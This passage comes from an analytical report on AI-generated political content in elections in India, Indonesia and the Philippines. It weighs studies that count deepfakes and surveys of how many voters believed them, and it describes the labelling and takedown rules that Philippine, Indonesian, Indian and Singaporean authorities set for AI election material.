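Official party accounts also used AI for ordinary electioneering. The BJP in Assam made an AI reel about a royal burial site that UNESCO had recognised while the party was in power, and Congress and Tamil Nadu's DMK illustrated their manifestos and governing plans with AI videos. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) found nothing false in the Congress and DMK videos, but they lacked the AI labels that new national rules required. Creators with no evident party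 link used AI to make jokes, including one in which Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin contested the election in Kerala.

Opponents of the BJP also made harsher material. In January, Assam's BJP president, Dilip Saikia, accused Congress of inciting violence with an AI image on X that showed the BJP's state headquarters in flames, according to Asianet Newsable. Bellingcat's finding of no hateful AI posts from Congress covers only official accounts in December. Some attacks had no known author, including a fake bulletin from the news channel Aaj Tak about a leaked intelligence report that predicted heavy losses for the BJP in Assam. CyberPeace's *Deepfake Video Falsely Shows Aaj Tak Reporting BJP Defeat in Assam Elections* found that no such report existed.

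### One Instagram account in Assam

The largest figures from the 2026 elections come from Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), the foundation based in the Netherlands that described the network of 273 accounts in Assam. Between November 2025 and early April 2026, it studied 2,462 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X, scored them against 13 signs of AI generation, and classified 432 as "very likely" or "likely" AI-made. Those posts had 45.4 million views. DAHRD called this the first "industrialised" AI disinformation operation in an Indian state election.

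BOOM (2026) reports that 102 AI posts from a single Instagram account, Politooons, had 40.2 million views, or 88% of that total. They were polished videos in Assamese and Hindi that warned of infiltrators and portrayed the chief minister as a strong leader. The other 330 posts had about 5.2 million views, an average of roughly 16,000 each, compared with nearly 400,000 for Politooons. Another account, Axomiyafiles, posted videos of an invented young Assamese woman who mixed cultural pride with politics, much like the fake Philippine students. Its AI videos drew about 161,000 views in all.

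DAHRD believes that Politooons is an organised operation rather than one person's hobby. BOOM does not report who owns Politooons, and the page's support for the BJP's themes does not prove that the party paid for it, so the 45.4 million views are limited evidence about official accounts. The count also excludes X, where the BJP's "Assam without BJP" video had drawn almost as many views as those 330 Facebook and Instagram posts combined.

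Some of the study's other numbers are hard to reconcile:

- **Likes.** DAHRD gives the 432 posts "over 100,000" likes in total, but BOOM reports 4.57 million for Politooons alone. The smaller number may leave that account out, or the larger one may include likes on its other posts.
- **Dates.** The Federal's *Assam election saw industrial-scale AI disinformation campaign* (2026) reports 70 AI posts in January, 58 in February and 18 in March. That makes 146 and leaves 286 for November, December and the first days of April.
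- **Versions.** The Quint's article on Assam gives DAHRD's totals as 158 AI posts with nearly 1.4 million views, out of 8,635 posts analysed. This seems to be an earlier version of the study. It cannot have included most of Politooons' views, and the monthly counts may be left over from it.
- **Fakes of Gogoi.** Both sets of totals include 31 items that target him. The Quint describes them as videos and images, but BOOM calls all 31 deepfake videos.

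These problems make DAHRD's totals too uncertain to compare with other elections, but they don't mean that DAHRD invented the posts, many of which journalists also saw. Counterview's *Report on AI-weaponised disinformation and institutional failure in the 2026 Assam election* (2026) calls the 432 posts "confirmed" AI, while DAHRD itself says only "likely". A list of visual signs can mistake heavy editing for AI and can miss good AI video. Dividing 432 by 2,462 to get an AI share of 18% would also be wrong, because the larger number includes posts on X and the smaller one doesn't. DAHRD also didn't draw a random sample of what people in Assam saw.

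The most misleading number is the 273 accounts' total of 407.4 million followers, which The Observer Post (2026) called a "combined audience of 407.4 million people". The total counts a person once for every account they follow, and it includes followers of leaders and parties all over India. Assam has roughly 25 million voters. The Federal also repeats a calculation that one post reaches four million people if 1% of these followers engage with it. For that to be true, every account would have to publish the same post, and no two accounts could share followers. The average AI post in the study had about 105,000 views, or about 16,000 if Politooons is excluded.

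DAHRD infers coordination from the same videos appearing on several accounts within hours. This is suggestive, but keen supporters who follow the same party pages could also repost a video that quickly. DAHRD's claim of a "propaganda-to-policy pipeline" needs more evidence. Instagram posts about Muslims buying up land preceded a February 2026 state law that restricted land sales to Muslims in certain areas. But the party behind the law had its own reasons for both the posts and the law, and may well have planned the law regardless of the posts.

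DAHRD also found 64 AI posts on Facebook and 108 on Instagram without a label, or 172 of the 432. BOOM says most posts carried no disclosure but does not give the status of the rest. The 31 items about Gogoi stayed up without warnings, and DAHRD found no case in which Meta or X had removed content. One prominent video, of the chief minister shooting, did disappear, but the account itself had probably deleted it. DAHRD recorded 119 alleged breaches of the Model Code of Conduct, the Election Commission's rules for campaigns, and found no public penalty for any of them. The code took effect on March 15, after most of the AI posts in the monthly counts had appeared. Neither BOOM nor The Federal prints a reply to these findings from the BJP, Politooons or the Election Commission.

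### "It's a deepfake"

As AI videos became common, politicians and officials also began to blame AI for things they disliked. In 2025, an old clip spread of Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, saying that Pakistan's intelligence service had recruited more Hindus than Muslims in India. He told a news channel that the clip was a deepfake, but Alt News traced it to a lecture he had given in Australia in 2014. Once people know how easy fakes are to make, a person can dismiss genuine evidence as AI, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend.

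During the Assam campaign, the BJP and Congress quarrelled over passport documents, and each accused the other of creating or altering images with AI, according to The Sentinel's *AI-Driven Disinformation Enters Assam's Election Battlefield for the First Time* (2026). Hindustan Times' *BJP slams Congress over 'AI image' of INDIA bloc's Ramlila Maidan rally* (2026) reports that the BJP attacked Congress in November 2026 after a former Congress MP shared on X an allegedly AI-made picture of the crowd at an opposition rally in Delhi. The rally did take place, so the picture, if AI-made, would have misrepresented only how many people came.

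### Preparing for Uttar Pradesh

After protests by young people in July 2026, the BJP changed the leadership of its national IT cell. The new head, Deepak Mhaske, took over on August 17 and promised "positive content" to answer an opposition that he said was using "AI in reels to twist facts and mislead people". Mehrotra (2026), in *Rap, memes, and internet slang mark BJP’s revamped digital outreach*, followed the party's accounts for the next few weeks. AI-generated visuals soon became prominent in their posts, along with rap and slang, and some used templates that targeted female politicians.

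Pages outside the parties' own accounts are also posting AI content ahead of the 2027 election in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. The Caravan's *Inside the shadowy world of political content propagation* describes an AI clip that shows the opposition leader Akhilesh Yadav as a pole dancer, with a caption about his condition after losing in 2027. It appeared on several Facebook pages that support the BJP, one of which has 2.6 million followers and paid to promote it. That page carries no party's name and belongs to a network linked to a private firm, Appinventiv. Viewers can tell that the clip isn't real footage, which makes it a "deep roast" in Daepp and colleagues' terms, but they can't see who commissioned it.

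## How common was AI-made content, and did it change what voters believed?

Published figures for the share of AI-made content around these elections range from 1% to 31%, mainly because researchers searched different kinds of material. The 1% is the share of popular WhatsApp messages, both true and false, that were AI-made. The 31% is Tsek.ph's figure for the Philippine midterms, where 11 of 35 claims based on altered media were likely deepfakes. Because all 35 involved altered media, AI was much more likely to appear among them than in an ordinary sample of messages.

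### Viral messages on WhatsApp

The lowest figure comes from Gupta and Mathews, who studied 500 mobile internet users in the north Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. They report that 1% of the study's 1,858 viral messages, fewer than two dozen, contained AI-generated content. The count excluded text and audio.

WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so researchers cannot sample them from outside and instead ask users to donate them. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) used donation software that skips groups with fewer than six members, removes names and phone numbers, and blurs faces. The software then picks out messages that WhatsApp has labelled "forwarded many times", which means they are at least five forwards away from the original sender.

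Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* describes an earlier sample from about 400 users, covering August to October 2023. Fewer than a dozen of some 2,000 viral items were AI-made. They included pictures of a futuristic railway station passed off as the new one in the temple city of Ayodhya, a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims, and a meme mocking Gandhi's non-violence. Garimella found no AI-written text, either because there was little of it in Hindi at the time or because nobody could recognise it.

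These samples are weak evidence about India as a whole. The 400 users were volunteers, a group Garimella calls a convenience sample, and their messages date from months before the campaign. Viral messages are also a small part of what people receive. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, by Nemani and Garimella, describes a later collection of 5.5 million messages from 3,127 people across Uttar Pradesh, covering April to September 2024. Only about 1% of those messages carried the label. A search of viral messages would also miss videos like those sent in Rajasthan, which each greeted one BJP volunteer by name, because people had no reason to forward them five steps.

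Misinformation was common in these groups even without AI. Garimella and colleagues classed more than 25% of the viral messages from a village in Jharkhand as misinformation, and 30% of those from Indonesian university students. The samples were small and unusual. They covered 31 Hindu men in the village and 74 students, and the students' messages date from after Indonesia's presidential vote. In both countries, hardly anyone in the groups challenged a false claim.

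Many people can come across AI content even when it is a small share of what they see. If 1% of items are AI-made and appear at random, someone who sees 100 items has a 63% chance of seeing at least one that is AI-made. That helps explain why 48% of users in an Indian School of Business study of more than 5,500 people reported seeing deepfakes on social media. The 48% figure may be inaccurate, because people can report only the fakes they recognised and may include genuine clips they mistook for fakes.

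### What fact-checkers counted

Google funded Project Shakti, in which about 50 Indian newsrooms and fact-checking groups worked together during the 2024 general election. Its coordinator, Syed Nazakat of the media company DataLEADS, said AI-generated material made up 2% of the content they checked, "far less than we expected" (Nyariki, 2024, *How India's Shakti project fact-checked the largest election in history at scale*). Images and videos of all kinds made up 86%. The project produced over 6,600 fact checks in three months. If the 2% refers to that set, about 130 of those checks involved AI-generated material.

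Fact-checkers uploaded the stories they had chosen to investigate to Shakti, so the collection was not a sample of what Indians saw. Local newspapers alerted them to rumours in their regions, and the newsrooms translated and republished the results. Like Tsek.ph's count, the total leaves out whatever nobody noticed and gives every item the same weight. Most of the fact-checkers published in only one or two languages, usually Hindi or English, though the newspapers' alerts will have reduced the bias towards those languages.

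*2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) reviews 258 election fact-checks by BOOM, a member of Shakti, in English, Hindi and Bengali from March to May 2024. Twelve of them, just under 5%, involved AI. Nine of the twelve were voice clones, including one of Mamata Banerjee singing a Hindu devotional song and two of television anchors announcing invented opinion polls. Old or unrelated footage accounted for 111 of the 258. Logically Facts (2024), which debunked 224 claims over a similar period, also found that old footage and simple edits were the most common methods.

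The AI share in Jacob's data rises from 5% to between 18% and 23% if it is measured against altered media alone, roughly as Tsek.ph did in the Philippines. The data include 53 BOOM fact-checks of cropped, morphed or otherwise manipulated media, and the exact share depends on whether those 53 already include the AI cases. Much of the gap between the Indian and Philippine figures therefore comes from the choice of denominator. The count also depends on which topics are included. BOOM's *AI generated scam ads, fake exit polls dominate misinformation in May* lists 13 AI items that month, but only three were about the election.

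Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a deepfake detector, prepared for 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes over three months but processed only 800 to 1,000. Vatsa thought the cost of making good fakes in Hindi and other Indian languages had deterred people. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024) gives the same explanation and predicts that fakes will spread to regional languages as the tools become cheaper. Audio was already easier to fake, and India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit saw more videos with synthetic soundtracks than deepfakes during the election, according to the World Economic Forum (2024).

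The language barrier had largely disappeared by the 2026 state elections, when anonymous accounts posted polished AI videos in Assamese and the BJP's videos played on differences between Bengali words. The 1% and 2% figures cover 2023 and 2024, so they can't be relied on for the present.

Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, found that 219 of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks in 2025 involved AI (20.5%), compared with 108 in 2024 (8.35%). The share grew faster than the number of cases because BOOM published fewer fact-checks in 2025. The 2024 percentage implies a total of about 1,290 that year. With the same total, the 2025 share would have been 17%.

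Much of that increase had nothing to do with elections. Chowdhury classed 78 of the 219 as "AI slop", cheaply produced synthetic pictures and videos meant to attract clicks, such as images of celebrities at a Hindu festival they had not attended. Another 45 involved deepfakes targeting prominent Indians, many of them after the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. In Bihar's state election that autumn, deepfakes of politicians accounted for nine of 77 fact-checks, or 12%. That is more than double BOOM's share for the general election, even though the nine leave out other possible uses of AI.

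Europe had a similar rise. The European Digital Media Observatory reported a record 252 AI cases among 1,605 fact-checking articles, or about 16% (EDMO, 2026). India's growth therefore probably has more to do with better and cheaper tools than with anything particular to its politics.

| Count | Period | Material searched | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp study cited by Gupta and Mathews | Published by 2024 | 1,858 viral messages | 1% |
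| Project Shakti, in Nyariki | 2024 general election | Election content its members checked | 2% |
| Jacob | March–May 2024 | 258 election fact-checks | 5% |
| Chowdhury | 2024 | All BOOM fact-checks | 8% |
| Tsek.ph | February–May 2025 | 35 claims using altered media | 31% |
| Chowdhury | 2025 | All 1,067 BOOM fact-checks | 21% |
| EDMO | Published January 2026 | 1,605 European fact-checks | 16% |

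Some published numbers are counts of cases rather than shares. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon read 1,536 news articles from the first half of 2024 and found 62 separate cases of AI use around India's election. Several articles can cover the same case, so dividing 62 by 1,536 would not give a meaningful share. In Indonesia, EngageMedia's *2025 is Indonesia’s Year of AI-ing Dangerously* counted 74 incidents involving AI and other new technologies in 2025, almost four times as many as before. That total includes a company that tracked people's phones, so it cannot be used as a count of election fakes.

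Other studies count AI use in what campaigns publish, whether or not the material is false. Bellingcat's figures for the four party branches in Assam and West Bengal add up to 98 posts with obvious AI imagery out of 1,050, or 9%. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) ran detection software on American candidates' websites, emails and posts on X and identified fewer than 10% of the items in every category as AI-generated. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Bellingcat's staff judged pictures by eye and the American study included text. Still, they suggest that even parties keen on AI made most of their material without it.

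### Two fakes and 1,919 Indonesian voters

The fullest evidence on belief comes from a survey in Indonesia by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI). Interviewers spoke to the same 1,919 voters in 34 provinces twice, between November 17 and 27, 2023, just before the official campaign, and between February 2 and 9, 2024, the week before the vote. In February, they played everyone two deepfakes, the recording of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan and the video of Prabowo Subianto speaking Arabic. After each one, they asked whether the person had come across it before and whether the event had really happened.

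| | Had seen or heard it | Believed it happened | Doubtful | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolds Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |

At least 9.6% of respondents believed the Arabic speech without remembering having seen it before, because more people believed it than had seen it. They may never have come across it if an interviewer had not shown it to them. Muhtadi and Wihardja, who analysed the survey, did not publish separate belief rates for people who already knew the clips, so the share of respondents each fake misled during the campaign could be anywhere from zero to about 18%.

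The answer "doubtful" is just as easy to misread. Respondents could otherwise say only that the event did happen or that they did not know, so they had no way to say that a clip was fake. A voter could have doubted the Paloh recording because the voices sounded wrong, because they liked Anies, or because being asked whether something "really took place" made them suspicious. The survey also did not include a genuine clip for comparison. If 60% of people would also have doubted a real speech, their doubts about the Arabic one show general distrust rather than skill at spotting AI.

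Muhtadi and Wihardja then tested whether people believed what suited their candidate. In November, respondents had rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each ticket. The researchers used those ratings to predict belief in February, adjusting for age, sex, income, education and religion. Because the ratings came first, belief in a clip people first encountered during the campaign could not have caused them. The results are odds ratios, so a ratio of 0.9 would mean that each extra point of support for a candidate was associated with 10% lower odds of believing the clip.

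People who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe the recording that humiliated him, a result that was statistically significant at the usual 95% level. People who leaned towards Anies or Ganjar Pranowo were also less likely to believe the Arabic speech, but this result was significant only at the 85% level, at which chance produces such results too often for researchers to rely on them. Leaning towards Prabowo made no clear difference.

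When Muhtadi and Wihardja used the February ratings instead of the November ones, the pattern became stronger, and Prabowo's supporters now did believe the Arabic speech more often. The researchers treat this as a check that supports their conclusion. But believing the speech could also have led people to support Prabowo, since someone who came to believe in December that he spoke fluent Arabic might have warmed to him by February.

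Respondents who had finished upper secondary school or university were also less likely to believe either clip than those who had not completed primary school. Internet users were more likely to have seen the clips but no more likely to believe them.

Partisanship mattered more for stories that involved no AI. Anies's supporters were more inclined to believe a false report that Gibran Rakabuming Raka had bought an Australian degree with 500 million rupiah of public money, and Ganjar's supporters were less inclined to believe that the Indonesian Communist Party had groomed him for the presidency. About 48% of respondents had heard the story that nepotism influenced the Constitutional Court ruling that let Gibran stand, and 31% believed it, more than believed either deepfake. These levels are not directly comparable, because interviewers had warned respondents that some of the stories were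 false.

### From seeing to voting

One person can account for many of a clip's views, so view counts don't show how many people saw it. The survey counted people, including those who came across a clip in a private chat. If 23.2% of an electorate of more than 200 million knew the Paloh recording, it had reached over 46 million voters, though the same survey suggests that most of them would have called it doubtful.

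People can also believe a fake without changing their vote. The recording was most believable to people who already disliked Anies and weren't going to vote for him anyway. AI content can also sway voters without deceiving them, since people could warm to Prabowo's chubby cartoon without believing anything false.

To find out whether a fake changes votes, researchers would have to show it to a random half of a group and compare the two halves afterwards. The ISEAS-LSI survey could not do this because everyone saw both clips. Researchers could also test the effect of an AI label or a politician's denial by showing it to only some of the viewers. Results from elsewhere may not apply to these three countries. A researcher interviewed by CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, cited a review which found that more than 80% of studies of misinformation took place in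 Western Europe or America.

India may differ. Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), an interview about a study by Sumitra Badrinathan, Simon Chauchard and others, describes misinformation spreading through families, caste groups and local WhatsApp groups "where trust is personal". Children learn to defer to elders, so they do not question what an uncle forwards. If that is right, who sent a clip may matter more than how realistic it looks, and people may trust a relative's word over an AI label.

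### Doubting what is real

Doubt about whether recordings are real helps politicians who want to disown a genuine one. In the clearest documented case in these countries, India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, dismissed a genuine clip of his 2014 lecture as a deepfake. The Indian politicians who asked for fake videos of their own candidates in 2024 wanted to create this doubt before any genuine recording appeared.

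In both cases, people tried to benefit from the liar's dividend, but neither case shows that listeners accepted the denial and thought better of the speaker as a result. Doval's denial was also easy to disprove because he had spoken in public and the full lecture survived. A false denial is more likely to succeed with a secretly recorded phone call, because there is no public original to compare it with.

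General worry is easier to measure. *Filipino concern over online disinformation hits record high* (Chua, 2025) reports that concern about false information online reached a record 67% in the Philippines in early 2025. Worried people may check more carefully, or they may dismiss anything they dislike. The Indonesian results leave the same question open, because people who call most clips doubtful may disbelieve the truth as well as fakes.

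### Did AI decide any of these elections?

Indonesia is the simplest case to test. Prabowo won about 59% of the vote and needed just over half to avoid a run-off, so AI would have had to win him roughly one in seven of his voters to make that difference. He was already ahead in the November survey, two months before the Paloh recording appeared, with an average rating of 6.8 out of 10 against 5.6 for Ganjar and 5.4 for Anies. His cartoon image was already circulating by then, so it could have contributed to his lead. But he also had the help of a popular president and the machinery of the state, which is enough to explain his lead without AI.

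In India's 2024 election, the BJP was among the most inventive users of AI and lost its majority. This weakens the claim that the technology wins elections, though the party might have lost more seats without it. The Philippine midterms produced a split result amid events that would have moved voters anyway. PCIJ's *Rewriting reality* (2025) lists Rodrigo Duterte's arrest and Sara Duterte's impeachment among the year's crises, and says that high demand for news gave cover to people planting false stories. No one has separated the effect of those stories on voters from the effect of the events themselves.

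Assam in 2026 is the best candidate for a case where AI content influenced voters. A single Instagram account's AI videos drew 40 million views there, and Gaurav Gogoi, the target of many other AI fakes, lost his own seat in Jorhat. Rizwan concludes that nobody can say with certainty whether AI disinformation widened Gogoi's defeat. The BJP's alliance already governed the state and won easily. Voters elsewhere voted out three governments on the same day, which suggests that local grievances mattered a great deal.

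Before the vote in Tamil Nadu, a forged cover of the magazine *Frontline* predicted a "Vijay wave", and the magazine blamed supporters of Vijay's party for spreading it. The party then came first, but the timing alone does not show that the cover influenced voters. It may have encouraged a few people, or its makers may have guessed the result correctly.

A small number of fakes can reach a very large number of people, so the 1% and 2% figures cannot support the opposite claim, that AI did not matter, although they are the evidence usually given for it. The Paloh recording was one of many thousands of items that circulated during Indonesia's campaign, yet nearly a quarter of voters had come across it.

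Most counts also cover only content that fact-checkers could call false. Fact-checkers have nothing to debunk in a translated speech, a cloned voice that greets a voter by name or a cartoon of a smiling general. The same is true of an invented scene of a mob in skull caps, which may harm Muslims in Assam whether or not it affects the election result. Daepp and colleagues saw relatively few deepfakes in India but found people using generative AI in more ways than the experts trying to guard against it had expected.

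Garimella, Gupta and Mathews take a more defensible middle position. They argue that AI strengthened campaigns that already had people and networks to spread their messages, and that distributing content was harder than making it. That was a fair account of 2024, but it fits the 2026 elections less well. Politooons found its audience through Instagram's recommendations as well as through any party network, and DAHRD's data cannot show how much each contributed.

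Small effects remain possible in all three countries. A shift of one percentage point in Indonesia would be about two million voters, but a survey of 1,919 people, with a margin of error of at least two points, could easily miss it.

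## What have governments and election authorities required?

Election authorities had to make rules about AI without knowing how much it influenced voters. The Philippine Commission on Elections (Comelec) wrote detailed instructions for campaigns, while India's government placed most of the obligations on platforms. Indonesia had no specific rule in 2024, but a court set a narrow one a year later. Singapore, by contrast, banned one kind of fake even when it was labelled.

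| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Deadline for removal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines: Resolution 11064 (2024) | Candidates and parties; anyone spreading election disinformation | Registered campaign accounts, notices on AI material | None | Up to six years in prison |
| Indonesia: Constitutional Court ruling (2025) | Candidates and parties | Recent, original pictures without excessive AI changes | None | None in the ruling |
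| India: IT rules (2026) | Platforms | Labels, permanent identifiers, detection tools | Three hours after an order | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts |
| Singapore: election advertising law (2024) | Publishers, platforms, internet providers | No realistic fakes of candidates during an election | "Within hours" of an order | Fine, prison or both; up to S$1 million for platforms |

### The Philippines: a warning as large as the candidate's name

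In September 2024, eight months before the midterms, the Philippine election commission (Comelec) adopted Resolution 11064, its *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology*. The guidelines required candidates and parties to register their official accounts, websites and podcasts by December 13. They also had to swear before a notary that they would not use these channels for disinformation and that no foreign entity would fund them.

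AI-made campaign material had to carry a notice explaining how AI had changed it and stating that everyone depicted had consented. On a poster, the notice had to be in a box, in type at least as large as the largest elsewhere on the poster. A video needed both a written and a spoken notice, at the beginning and the end. Under these rules, a billboard of Prabowo Subianto's cartoon would have needed a notice in type at least as large as his name. The consent requirement would also have barred a party from publishing an AI parody of a rival without the rival's permission, and from using AI to depict Suharto, who is dead and could not consent.

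The resolution also prohibited anyone, candidate or not, from using fake accounts, coordinated networks, deepfakes or shallowfakes to spread disinformation about a candidate or the election. Comelec's task force could order suspects to explain themselves, file complaints against them and ask platforms to remove their posts.

The penalties come from an older law, the Omnibus Election Code. They are one to six years in prison, a permanent ban from public office and loss of the right to vote, according to the Daily Tribune's *Comelec warns vs fake posts claiming barangay polls are postponed* (2026). Comelec relied on a section about false reports on ballot printing, a postponement, a change of polling place or "the general conduct of the election". That section clearly covers a fake announcement of a cancelled vote. It is a weaker fit for a fake endorsement, like the one that used the president's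 wife, and a defendant could argue that Comelec had stretched the law.

At first, private citizens had to register too if their pages existed mainly to help or harm a candidate. On October 30, 2024, the Makabayan bloc, an alliance of left-wing parties, told Comelec that the resolution was "overbroad" and could restrict free speech and privacy. Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, replied that it would not infringe on freedom of expression and that he was open to talks, according to ABS-CBN News' *Comelec* (2024). Within weeks the commission made registration optional for private supporters, as *Comelec drops social media registration rule* (2024) reported. In the amended resolution, the commission called free expression "a cornerstone of a democratic society", as quoted in PTV News' *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*. The change did little to weaken the rule, because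 people secretly paid to promote a candidate were never likely to register.

Comelec also used the resolution against conduct that had nothing to do with AI. In April 2025 it gave four candidates in Masbate province five days to explain an emergency-alert message that told people to vote for them, according to *Masbate bets issued show cause orders over alert system use* (Argosino, 2025). The commission cited its clause on fake news, although an appeal for votes is not a factual claim.

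Resolution 11064 covered only the 2025 elections, but the National Privacy Commission has since taken a position that applies to everyone at any time. On August 11, 2026, it warned that using AI to generate pictures or videos from a real person's face or likeness, and then sharing them, is illegal under data privacy law, as Ramirez (2026) reported in *Using real person's face, likeness in AI media is illegal*. Read literally, the warning would cover a harmless caricature of a senator as well as the false order to the armed forces, but not the invented students who defended Sara Duterte, because their faces did not belong to real people.

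Paid commenting networks remain a gap in Philippine law. In May 2026 Melvin Matibag, director of the National Bureau of Investigation, said the bureau had "no legal basis or legal cover to go after troll farms" and would probably propose a bill (Escosio, 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). The bureau had taken down more than 2,000 fake accounts with Meta's help since he took office, but the cybercrime law mainly helps it pursue scammers. It wants Congress to authorise it to monitor troll farms, fake accounts and deceptive AI content. If that included watching citizens' political accounts, it would probably revive the objections Makabayan made to compulsory registration.

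### Indonesia: how much retouching is too much?

Indonesia's election commission took a "hands-off stance" on AI during the 2024 campaign, according to *AI and Elections* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. The communications ministry had issued a circular on AI ethics, but it was only guidance. Hadi and Gandryani (2025), two legal scholars, wrote in the Indonesian parliament's law journal that the country still had no rule specifically about AI in campaigns.

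Indonesia's closest thing to a requirement on generative AI in elections is a Constitutional Court ruling of January 2, 2025. At a hearing in December 2023, before the presidential vote, the lawyer Gugum Ridho Putra argued that nothing limited how far candidates could polish their images, according to the court's report, *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025). The court ruled after both the presidential and regional elections were over.

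Indonesia's election law includes the "self-image" of candidates and parties in its definition of campaigning. The Constitutional Court ruled that the phrase is constitutional only if it means original and recent pictures that nobody has "excessively edited/manipulated" with AI, according to its *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025). The judges reasoned that heavily altered pictures misinform voters and may lead them to vote against their true preferences. An expert quoted in Antara's *Pakar nilai penting putusan MK yang atur pelarangan kampanye dengan AI* supported the decision, saying that people with little commitment to politics often choose a candidate by appearance.

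The court did not define "excessively", so officials will have to decide case by case. Its wording also covers only pictures. Gugum wanted the law to cover voices as well, or at least to require a readable notice on manipulated material. The judges said this would amount to writing new law, and that legislators could consider it when they revise the election law.

Prabowo's cartoon would probably fail the court's test. A hand-drawn version might pass the part about AI, even though it would flatter him just as much. The test would not cover the fake recording of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan, because it was audio and because his opponents, rather than Anies himself, had a reason to spread it.

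### India: new duties for platforms

India's IT ministry published draft rules on AI in October 2025, according to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026) reported that the ministry issued the final version on February 10, 2026, giving platforms ten days to prepare before the rules took effect on February 20.

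The rules define synthetic content as AI-made or altered images, audio and video that appear real. They exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. The definition does not cover AI-written text, so a network like Operation High Five could post its comments without a label.

India requires platforms to put a prominent label or spoken notice on synthetic content. They must also embed permanent metadata and a unique identifier in the file so that investigators can trace where it came from, according to Outlook Money's *India's IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). They may not let anyone remove or hide these disclosures, as LatestLaws' *Rules to regulate AI generated content notified* explains. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that companies must actively look for unlawful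 AI content, which depends on their tools recognising it in India's many languages.

Platforms now have three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after receiving a takedown notice, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). The notice can come from a court or the government. The new limits apply to all content, not only AI posts, as *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) points out, so a rule presented mainly as a response to deepfakes also speeds up the removal of ordinary articles and cartoons. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post.

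During the 2024 general election, India's Election Commission told political parties to take down fakes within three hours of learning about them. In October 2025, before the state election in Bihar, it told parties and candidates to label AI material. The label had to cover at least a tenth of an image, or the first tenth of an audio clip. Campaigns also had to name whoever produced the material and keep records of it.

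These instructions apply to a party's own videos but not to videos from anonymous accounts like Politooons. They had little visible effect between elections. Few of the party AI posts that Bellingcat examined that December carried a label. DAHRD later found no public penalty for any of the breaches it alleged in Assam.

### Singapore's ban

Singapore's parliament took a narrower approach in October 2024. Its ban runs from the day the president formally calls an election until the polls close. In *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo (2024), the minister for digital development, listed four conditions for a post to be banned: it must be online election advertising, be digitally generated or altered, look realistic, and show a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The ban covers ordinary digital editing as well as AI. Labelling a fake does not make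 it legal, because some viewers will miss the label and others can remove it before reposting.

The ban also covers fakes that flatter a candidate, and rivals can ask officials to examine them. This would have helped with the fake of Prabowo speaking fluent Arabic, because he had little reason to deny it himself. The ban would not have covered the Suharto video or the fake endorsements by Bollywood actors, because neither showed a candidate. It also excludes private family chats. Teo said the law would not affect most satire and memes, because they were caricatures that a reasonable person could tell from fact.

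*New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024), from the digital ministry, MDDI, describes how the rules are enforced. The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can order people, platforms and internet providers to remove or block a fake. Candidates who request this may have to declare that the clip is false, and officials then examine it themselves. A candidate who knowingly disowns a genuine recording can lose their seat, so trying to exploit the liar's dividend is risky. People whose posts are removed can appeal to the Returning Officer and then to a court, though in a nine-day campaign the judgment might come after the vote.

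The ban first applied from April 15, 2025 until the polls closed on May 3, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025). Teo said afterwards that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes and that most of the AI content was light-hearted (Marketing-Interactive, *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister*, 2025). The broadcaster CNA counted 73 AI-generated or altered TikTok videos about the election in five days, some of which showed politicians in football kit or imperial robes. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) cites that count and reports its own survey of 2,071 voters, about a third of whom said they had come across AI-manipulated content at least sometimes.

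It is hard to know whether the ban caused this. Forgers may have feared the penalties, or seen little to gain in such a short campaign. The government ordered Meta to block several Facebook posts during the campaign, but the home affairs ministry said these were election advertising by foreigners, which a separate rule forbids (MHA, 2025). The digital ministry said it made no removal requests about fake accounts but helped Meta investigate them (MDDI, 2025).

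### Fast removal and free expression

India's government wants quick removal because deepfakes can cause "irreversible reputational harm, electoral interference, and public disorder", in the words of LawStreet Journal (2026). The Assam BJP's shooting video, for example, passed a million views within hours, so a platform with 36 hours to act could have removed it long after most viewers had seen it.

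But the three hours begin when a platform receives an order, not when someone posts a fake. Such a limit would have saved little time with the false order to the armed forces, because Philippine officials took about three days to respond to it publicly. Platforms can also act quickly without a fixed limit. Around the 2025 midterms, Meta removed some election content within an hour, according to the Philippine technology department, quoted in Malaya's *Meta steps up take down of election-related fake news* (2025).

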